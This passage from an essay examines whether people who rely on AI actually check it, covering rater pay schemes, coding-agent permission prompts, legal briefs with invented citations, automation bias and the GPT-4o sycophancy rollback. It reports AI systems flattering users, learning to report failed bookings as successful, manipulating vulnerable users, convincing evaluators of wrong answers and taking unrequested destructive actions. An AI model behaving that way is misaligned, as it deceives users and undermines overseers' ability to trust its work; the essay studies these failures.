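Other experiments did find that money reduces over-reliance. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. One of the five studies varied the bonus for correct answers, and over-reliance fell as the bonus rose. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Their other results fit this view. For example, people used explanations less and over-relied more when the explanations were harder to understand.

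In an experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes* (2024), participants learned how large a bonus they could get and lost part of it for every wrong answer. They relied on the AI more appropriately than participants without this pressure.

The tasks and payment rules may explain why Google DeepMind's result was different. Someone who traces a path through a maze can be certain whether the AI's exit is right, but someone who spends twenty minutes on an obscure factual claim may still be unsure, and a confident AI verdict can then sway them. The payment rules also created different incentives. Losing money for every mistake makes each answer count equally, whereas a threshold gives people who are far below it or safely above it little reason to try harder.

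Holstein and colleagues show why even a perfectly rational person might over-rely. Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that the person would be right without it. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a person earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of answering herself. She should accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than her own. If the reward rises to 18 pence, the largest gap she should accept falls to just under 6 points. A larger stake in accuracy reduces over-reliance in this model but never eliminates it, because she would always trade some accuracy for less effort.

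Holstein and colleagues proposed closing the remaining gap by paying extra for correct answers that people work out themselves. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then accepted the suggestion or moved to another screen to choose an answer. The experiment compared ways of paying for correct answers and had no unpaid group. One group received 6 pence for any correct answer. A second received 3 pence, plus 3 more for solving the problem themselves. A third received 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving it themselves when the AI had low confidence.

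Participants in the first group accepted the AI's suggestion about half the time. This fell to 13% with the bonus on every photograph and 20% with the targeted bonus. Accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% in the first group, 63.2% with the bonus on every photograph and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. The paper reports both differences as highly significant, but the effect size it gives for the targeted bonus is only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, an effect of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, not the 5 that the paper reports. The fall in reliance is still large enough to be convincing, but the gain in accuracy could easily be chance.

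Some participants also collected the bonus without doing the work, by choosing to solve the problem and then entering the AI's suggestion. The group with a bonus on every photograph chose to solve and gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Many of these matches may have been honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they had done it for the money. An employer who looked only at how often people accepted the AI's answer would have overestimated how independently people worked.

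The largest of these experiments found that pay made people rely more on advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked almost 1,500 participants to estimate the nightly price of Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some earned a fixed fee, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed for a prize. After making their own estimates, many also saw an algorithm's and could then revise theirs.

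Participants with either kind of incentive spent longer on the task and moved further towards the algorithm's estimate. Moving towards the estimate was sensible, because their own first guesses added almost no information about the price beyond what the algorithm provided. The extra time shrank quickly, however. People who earned more for accuracy spent about 15 seconds longer than others on the first apartment, but only about 3 seconds longer on each of the last five.

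It is less clear that incentives improved the estimates. An early abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that performance increased, but Greiner and colleagues' 2024 abstract mentions only effort and reliance. In the detailed results, incentives did not reliably reduce the error in people's final estimates. Access to the algorithm reduced the error far more than any payment scheme did.

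Pay for accuracy encourages people to do whatever they think will make them right. They check the AI more if they can solve a maze themselves, while they follow the algorithm if they know little about Viennese rents. Following the algorithm is correct only if it is better than they are, and people can misjudge this. The early Vienna abstract mentions experiments by Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990) in which incentives seemed to encourage unproductive effort instead of reliance on a useful algorithm. Google DeepMind's raters faced the opposite problem, since the AI was less accurate than they were on the hard sentences. A bonus would have improved their verdicts only if it made them better at telling *when* the AI was wrong.

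### Golden questions

All these experiments had an answer key. A company that buys millions of ratings cannot have three trained fact-checkers judge every item, and it would not need the ratings if it could. But it can hide a few *golden questions*, whose answers are already known, among the rest and base a rater's bonus on those.

Golden questions, which have known answers, work only if raters cannot recognise them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add that the answers must be clear. If careful people split evenly between two AI answers, a rater's choice is no evidence of her effort. To find clear cases cheaply, they pick the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where its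 confidence was highest. They suggest that human experts could then remove unsuitable questions.

In a test of this method, 90 people each chose the safer of two AI answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic fee. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking golden questions. The others saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer, a common way to test attention in surveys.

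Among people who saw the ordinary-looking questions, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the added instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points with the ordinary-looking questions and 7 with the added instructions, but this difference could be chance with so few people. The experiment shows that golden questions help identify careful raters, but it doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn it.

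Choosing golden questions by a reward model's certainty has two drawbacks. The chosen questions are usually easy, so a rater can pass them and still miss subtle flaws such as the skipped customers. The reward model also learned from earlier raters, and if they favoured confident, agreeable answers, it may be certain about some comparisons for the wrong reason. A new rater who correctly rejects an agreeable answer because it contains a false claim would then lose her bonus, unless an expert had noticed the faulty question.

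Adding golden questions makes the test more reliable, but it reduces the company's loss from not being able to observe effort only slowly. In the model that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus, where n is the number of golden questions. If a rater's effort never changed, the chance of misjudging her would fall exponentially with n, but a rater who is almost certain to pass has a reason to relax until passing is in doubt again. Taken literally, this rate means that going from 25 golden questions to 100 leaves about 42% of the loss.

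Pay that rises steadily with the score does better, because a rater always gains something by improving. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it is a quarter as large with 100 questions as with 25. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Humans Help LLMs* that no other contract makes the loss shrink faster in their version of the model. These results assume that raters dislike risk, can adjust their effort in small steps and know how effort affects their chances. Google DeepMind's raters may not have behaved this way, because they probably couldn't tell whether they were near the 80% threshold.

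### Paying people to agree

A company with no answer key can compare raters with each other. In the simplest scheme, two people judge the same output, and each earns a bonus if their verdicts match. This works well if careful people are most likely to agree on the correct verdict. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) found some support for the idea. According to Holstein and colleagues' summary of the experiment, workers judged more accurately when they were paid and had to consider their peers' responses than when they were only paid.

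Paying for agreement can also reward a shared mistake. Suppose a company pays each of two raters $1 if they give the same verdict on the script that skips customers with no email address. The script reads well, and eight out of ten raters approve it without noticing the problem. One rater reads it carefully and finds the flaw. If she rejects the script, she has a 20% chance of matching the other rater, so she expects to earn 20 cents. If she approves it, she expects to earn 80 cents, the same as if she had approved it without reading it.

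Majorities are often wrong on difficult material. In the Google DeepMind study, the majority of ordinary raters gave the wrong verdict on about 19% of the full set of sentences. A rater paid to match the majority would have lost money for each correct verdict on those sentences.

*Peer prediction* tries to fix this by changing the size of the reward. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, score a rater on how well her report predicts what another rater will report. A rare verdict is harder to match by guessing, so a match on one can earn more. Suppose the company still pays $1 when two raters both approve a script but $5 when both reject it. The careful rater now expects $1 from rejecting the script and 80 cents from approving it, so she does better by reporting honestly. A rater who sees nothing wrong expects hardly anyone else to reject the script, so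 she still approves it.

However, which rewards work depends on how many raters notice the flaw. If only one in twenty of the others notices it, rejecting the script pays an average of 25 cents and approving it pays 95, so the careful rater again earns more by hiding what she found. To choose the rewards, the company needs a good estimate of how many people will notice flaws, which is close to what it was trying to find out.

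*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a method that does not need this estimate. A rater gains a point when her verdict on an item matches another rater's verdict on the same item, and loses a point when her verdict on one item matches the other rater's verdict on an unrelated item. Two raters who approve everything without looking always match in both comparisons, so their average score is zero.

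Paying raters according to how much more often they agree about the same script than about unrelated scripts still rewards judging by appearances. Suppose half of all scripts are neatly laid out, half are correct, and neatness is unrelated to correctness. If every rater approves the neat scripts, two raters always agree about the same script and agree half the time about unrelated ones, so they score 0.5 on average. A rater who instead tests each script agrees with the others half the time in both cases, so she scores zero. If everyone tested the scripts perfectly, they would also score 0.5, but glancing at the layout takes only a few seconds.

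RLHF raters often share preferences for features that are easy to see, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user. Paying them to agree with each other may reduce random clicking but also strengthen these preferences, which training then amplifies.

Raters may also disagree for legitimate reasons. If one prefers short answers and another prefers detailed ones, a bonus for matching would push both to guess what the typical rater likes. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore propose *self-consistency* checks, which compare a rater's answers with her earlier ones. In their model, a rater gives a comparison her full attention with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If she sees the same comparison twice and her real preference hasn't changed, she gives the same answer with probability (1 + η²)/2.

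Checking whether a rater repeats her own answers can work better than comparing her with an expert. Suppose two careful people agree on about 75% of comparisons. A rater who pays attention 80% of the time will match the expert on 70% of them, and one who pays attention half the time will match on 62.5%, so the company would need many comparisons to tell the two raters apart. When the company gives them the same comparisons twice, the more attentive rater repeats her answer 82% of the time and the other 62.5%, a much larger difference.

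The company must keep the two versions far enough apart that raters don't remember what they chose. Even then, consistency measures attention rather than whether the verdicts are correct. A rater who always picks the longer answer will agree with herself every time without reading either one.

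## Do people check AI work that they are going to use?

A programmer who lets an AI run the wrong command on her computer can lose a week's work, far more than a paid rater has at risk. Some of the best evidence on whether programmers in this position check the AI's work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes programs and runs them on the user's computer. Until August 2026, its default settings required it to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file.

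Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. Both articles explain why Anthropic was offering an automatic check in place of the prompts, so the company had an interest in showing that human review is weak.

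A high approval rate is not proof of carelessness, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if dangerous commands are rare.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, a higher rate than for permission prompts. They have a stake in the output in both cases, so the size of the stake can't fully explain the difference. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day, usually in the middle of something else. A plan describes what the agent is going to build, and the user knows better than anyone what she wanted. She may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind, so not every rejection means she caught an error. And people who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't.

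Many users turn off the permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. These users decided once that checking each command was not worth the interruption, rather than gradually becoming less attentive.

AI systems damaged the projects of some users who had turned off approval prompts, and of some who had kept them on. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The rate in ordinary sessions is presumably much lower,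 because Anthropic looked only at flagged ones.

### A dangerous command among safe ones

To measure how often people notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

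Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session about 17% did, and after 50 or more prompts only about 5% did.

The testers had no stake in the code because it wasn't theirs and they were never going to run it. The study had no comparison group of people working on their own projects, so it can't show how much a stake would have helped. Users might do better than the testers because they have files to lose and know which ones matter. A tester might also have reasoned, correctly, that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting.

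But users might do worse than testers. Someone who has used Claude Code for months has seen thousands of prompts, far more than any tester saw. The agent also waits for her answer, so she has a small stake in approving each command to get her own work moving again. A better experiment would show volunteers the same planted, harmless prompt and randomly assign each of them to work on their own project or a borrowed one.

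The testers' stake presumably stayed the same throughout the session, so something else explains the fall from 17% to 5%. Fast clickers may have reached more prompts, so that the late group contained more people who had never been reading. Otherwise, repetition made the testers less attentive.

### Less approval, more interruption

Users may also supervise in ways that a count of approvals misses. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, however, interruptions became more common. Users with about ten sessions stopped the agent during 5% of its turns, and experienced users did so during about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's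 messages.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble. Users' reasons for interrupting partly support this interpretation. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, but some users just wanted to take the next step themselves.

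The same pattern could have other causes. New users start with manual approval because it is the default, and may take time to discover that they can change it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, which would leave only users who trusted it from the start.

Watching an agent work helps more with slow errors than with fast ones. If an agent spends twenty minutes rewriting the wrong module, a user who glances at the screen after five minutes can save most of that time. If it deletes a table, the command finishes before she has read it. Such irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents on its public API. When a mistake is easy to undo, a user loses little by finding it afterwards, so skipping the check beforehand can be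 sensible. The danger is that she also skips it for the rare command that can't be undone.

Some evidence suggests that lighter supervision did not hurt results. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code also improved over those months, so the staff had less to correct.

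### Knowledge of the task

Everyone who uses Claude Code for real work has some stake in the result, but their knowledge varies widely, so we can compare people who differ in skill but all have a stake. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task at hand. So an accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notices the case it handles wrongly.

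A session counted as a verified success if the user seemed to achieve their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions were verified successes 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Novices also gave up more often, with 19% of their troubled sessions failing without anyone having written any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

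A programming background mattered much less. Across all sessions, people in software jobs reached verified success 30% of the time and people in other jobs 26%. Knowing what the right result looks like seems to help more. This is the second condition for good feedback, being able to see the flaw, and novices did not gain that ability by wanting the script to work.

This measure of expertise does not fully separate skill from stake, though. The signs of expertise that the model used included what the user asked Claude to verify and whether she corrected it, so someone who checks more because she has more to lose would look more expert. Passing tests are also an imperfect sign of success. The script that skips customers with no email address could pass every test its author thought to write, and the session would count as a verified success.

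Experts also have more to check. A typical prompt from an expert leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words for a novice.

### Maintainers and their own code

The people who will maintain AI-written code for years perhaps have the strongest stake in it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 such people, run in 2025 by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. The developers completed 246 real tasks on large public software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, and paid the developers $150 an hour.

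The developers checked the AI's work a great deal. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. All of the developers said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Screen recordings of 44 tasks showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, which would be about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

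The maintainers' checking seems to have worked. Another developer typically reviewed each finished piece of work before it was added to the project. If the maintainers had accepted many bad AI suggestions, they would probably have spent more time on fixes after review when they used AI. Becker and colleagues found only a minor difference in that time and judged the quality of the submitted work to be similar with and without AI.

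The gap between the 44% and the 97% of permission prompts that Claude Code users approve does not show that maintainers are far more careful. Accepting code is a different decision from letting a command run, and the maintainers were using early-2025 models that made more mistakes. They were also experts on their own projects, knew that a colleague would read the result, and earned the same hourly rate however long they took. Any of these could make a person check more. The experiment does show that people with a stake will read AI output line by line under some conditions.

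They judged the tool as a whole much less accurately than they judged its code. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% *longer* when they could use AI. They were not bad at estimating time in general, since the tasks they expected to take longer usually did.

A plausible reason is that a maintainer can see faulty code but can't see how long the task would have taken without AI, because she does each task only once. A stake gives her a reason to look for errors, but not a way to make that comparison. If she had rated the assistant on whether it saved her time, her honest answer would have been wrong.

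METR (2026) tried to update the measurement with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both results are statistically compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour, probably also discouraged some people. METR thinks AI probably saved more time than estimated.

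People's estimates of how much AI helps them have grown faster than these measurements. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

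Within companies, reviewing code has become a larger part of developers' jobs. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers collected by the software company Faros AI. Output per developer rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code submission all rose several times faster. Developers can spend more time reviewing and still miss more errors if the volume or difficulty of the code grows faster than the attention they can give it.

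### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

The maintainers rejected most of what an unreliable AI gave them. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how professionals' effort changes when the AI improves. He hired 181 recruiters from a freelance platform and asked each to review 44 applications for a software job, deciding from each CV whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers.

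Each recruiter worked either without an AI or with one that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time. The instructions stated how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone, then eight with the AI and feedback after each one on whether they were right, and finally 32 without feedback. They earned their usual wage, about $40 an hour on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. The bonus gave them a stake in accuracy, but they would never work with the people they chose.

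Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate made less accurate decisions than those given one that was 75% accurate. They spent less time on each application and more often selected whoever the AI recommended. The difference came from the more experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but, when given the better AI, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. In the group with a perfect AI, departing from its recommendations could only make decisions less accurate.

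In Dell'Acqua's model, a better AI can lead to worse decisions even if the recruiter is perfectly rational. She can follow the AI or put in effort to find out for certain whether the applicant is good. This effort, C, is measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to her. She makes the effort only if the AI's signal leaves the chance that the applicant is good between C and 1 − C.

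Suppose half of the applicants are good and C is a tenth. If the AI alone would be right 75% of the time, she checks 80% of applications and makes the wrong decision on 1% of them. If the AI alone would be right 87.5% of the time, she checks only 41% and is wrong on about 1.6%. She is better off, because the effort she saves matters seven times as much to her as the extra mistakes, but her client is worse off, because he has to work with the people she picks. The AI has to be much more accurate before her mistakes fall below 1%. If it would be right 97% of the time on its own, she is wrong on about 0.7%.

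The model exaggerates the value of effort by assuming that a recruiter who tries is always right, when nobody can tell for certain from a CV how its owner scored on a mathematics test. An employer would also want to know whether either group of recruiters did better than the 85% that anyone could achieve by always accepting the better AI's advice. Collins (2024) raises this question about the experiment in *Human-AI collaboration*, asking whether it is better for the human to be asleep.

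### Invented cases in court

Lawyers can lose money and reputation if they get the law wrong in a court filing, yet some have filed AI-written arguments that cite nonexistent cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, lawyers suing an airline used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned them, they produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge found "acts of conscious avoidance" and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

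The case became famous, and the software developer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. By May 2025, he was calling that hope naive (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database grew from 149 cases to 690 between June and December 2025. It reached 1,455 in May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill.

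Those counts work out to about three new entries a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since then. The rate has hardly changed during 2026, though AI use has presumably kept growing. It is hard to draw conclusions about carelessness from these rates because nobody knows how many filings used AI and got every citation right, or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

Penalties for lawyers who file AI-fabricated citations have grown. In June 2026 a Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in the country according to an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had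 uncovered them.

Even small penalties should make checking worthwhile. Suppose a lawyer needs 40 minutes to look up every case in a brief, and her time is worth $300 an hour. The check costs $200, so a $5,000 fine justifies it if the chance of being fined is above 4%. Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that specialist legal research tools hallucinate 17–33% of the time. At the lower rate, five independent searches would produce at least one hallucination about 60% of the time. Checking would then be worthwhile if the chance of the court noticing one and imposing the fine were above about 7%.

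So the size of the stake probably isn't the main problem. A lawyer who skips this check more likely believes that the AI hardly ever invents anything, or hasn't thought about whether it does.

Some lawyers repeated their first error or corrected it badly. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a lawyer who relied on inaccurate or fictitious cases in three filings in the same dispute. The judge barred him from the case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were not real. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI committee, so he must have known the risk. The court fined him $2,500.

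Lawyers who share a brief can rely on each other to check it, like the five engineers who share a loss. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute.

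A lawyer's client often has more to lose than the lawyer. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer who had submitted police testimony invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer's client risked staying in prison if the appeal failed.

According to a statement quoted by Willison, most American cases of this kind come from people who represent themselves, even though they bear the whole loss and so have the strongest incentive to check. Many may not know that AI can invent a case, or how to look one up. They may also use AI more than lawyers do, so their share of the cases doesn't show that they check less. But the cases do show that a strong incentive to check doesn't make up for lacking the means to do it.

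### Why checking stops

When errors are rare, a supervisor may stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort, as the checking model predicts. People who keep checking also become worse at finding errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search pictures for a particular type of object. When half of the pictures contained the object, people missed it in 7% of those pictures. When only 1% contained it, they missed it in 30%. A user who reads every prompt from a coding agent faces the same difficulty if the agent rarely runs a dangerous command.

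Habituation happens without any decision. After a person has seen fifty identical prompts that were all safe to approve, the sight of another is enough to make her click. A larger stake may not help much, because she has to notice that a prompt is unusual before she can think about what she might lose. This could explain why users approve commands so readily but scrutinise plans, which appear less often and differ each time.

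Verification also takes time, and how much depends on the field. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an output may take as much knowledge as producing it. A user can sometimes save time by testing the result instead of reading it. The engineer could spend a minute counting the customers in the old and new tables and discover that records are missing, without reading the script.

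A long run of success builds trust, sometimes more than the record justifies. Suppose 2% of an assistant's outputs contain an error and the user learns of only one error in ten. There is a 67% chance that she will learn of none in her first 200 outputs, although about four of them will be faulty. If she concludes that errors of every kind are rare, she will stop checking too soon.

### Being answerable for accuracy

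Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before AI could write code. They call it *automation bias*, which means that people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid's advice even though better information contradicts it. Approving a dangerous command because the agent proposed it is an error of commission, and so is filing a legal brief that cites a case the AI invented.

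In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flying task. Those who monitored their instruments without help did better than those who had a highly reliable but imperfect aid. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by the same researchers, tested whether holding people accountable for their performance would help.

Whether people checked depended on what they were accountable for. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as how quickly they responded, did not have this benefit. Skitka and colleagues traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission partly to ignoring the other instruments and partly to believing that the aid had better judgement.

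An engineer who answers to her manager for how many features she ships may not check the AI's work any more carefully as a result. If she also has to explain any missing records, she has a reason to count the records.

Professionals may respond less to such instructions. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This may only be because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. The instruction may have had little effect because trained pilots already felt as responsible as they were going to.

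Lawyers have always been accountable for what they file, but the penalty comes months later, and only if someone notices the error. Participants in the flying task, by contrast, knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves. Some courts are now trying to make lawyers accountable sooner. UNC Law Library describes a new rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This makes lawyers answerable for accuracy when they file, while they can still look up the cases. But if they have to sign the same statement every time, some may come to treat it like another permission prompt and sign without checking.

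## Do people who depend on an assistant rate it accurately?

Users decide whether to use an AI's work, as when a programmer approves a command or a lawyer files a brief. Many also rate it, usually by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI gave these clicks more influence over ChatGPT and had to withdraw the resulting model within days. A developer might have expected the clicks to make better training data than paid raters' judgments, because someone about to act on an answer has more at stake.

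### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

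Changing how much weight each signal gets can have this effect even if no signal changes direction. In the earlier example of a model and a false belief, training at β = 5 raised the share of answers that agreed with the belief from 20% to 65%. Suppose that users' clicks favour agreement as strongly as the raters did there, and that the primary signal favours correction equally strongly. Training on the primary signal alone would cut agreement to about 3%. With equal weights, the two signals cancel out and agreement stays at 20%. If the clicks get 70% of the weight, agreement rises to 36%.

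Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

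The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

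The testers came closer to the truth than the users, though they were not going to rely on the model's advice in their own lives. This is only weak evidence that a stake makes ratings worse, because the testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. They were also more worried about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. As employees of a company about to launch a product, they may also have had a stake in the model being accepted, which would make their doubts more impressive.

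The testers may also have had better information. A user who asks ChatGPT about her business plan may care far more than a tester about the quality of the advice, but if ChatGPT calls the plan brilliant, she can't tell whether the plan is good or the model praises every plan. A tester can submit ten plans, including some terrible ones, and compare the answers.

Users may have helped to expose the problem too. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. In its account, OpenAI does not say which of these convinced it there was a problem, or measure how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

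### Earlier warnings

Researchers had found factors that contribute to this failure before OpenAI released the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined comparisons that paid workers had made while chatting with a model. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the worker chose.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model on human approval and gave evaluators only three to ten minutes to decide whether a computer program or an answer about a long text was correct. Training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every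 test the evaluators wrote.

Those evaluators did not depend on the answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing users with a stake. The researchers trained models on ratings from users simulated by a language model. In one setting, an assistant booked travel through a system that sometimes failed, and it learned to report that failed bookings had succeeded. A real traveller would have a stake in getting the ticket, but if she rates the assistant when she reads the confirmation, she will give it a good rating.

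Williams, Carroll and colleagues also made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. The experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but its users were simulated, so it does not show how often real people give them.

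### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people rate an AI that takes their side. They first measured how often 11 leading models do so. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

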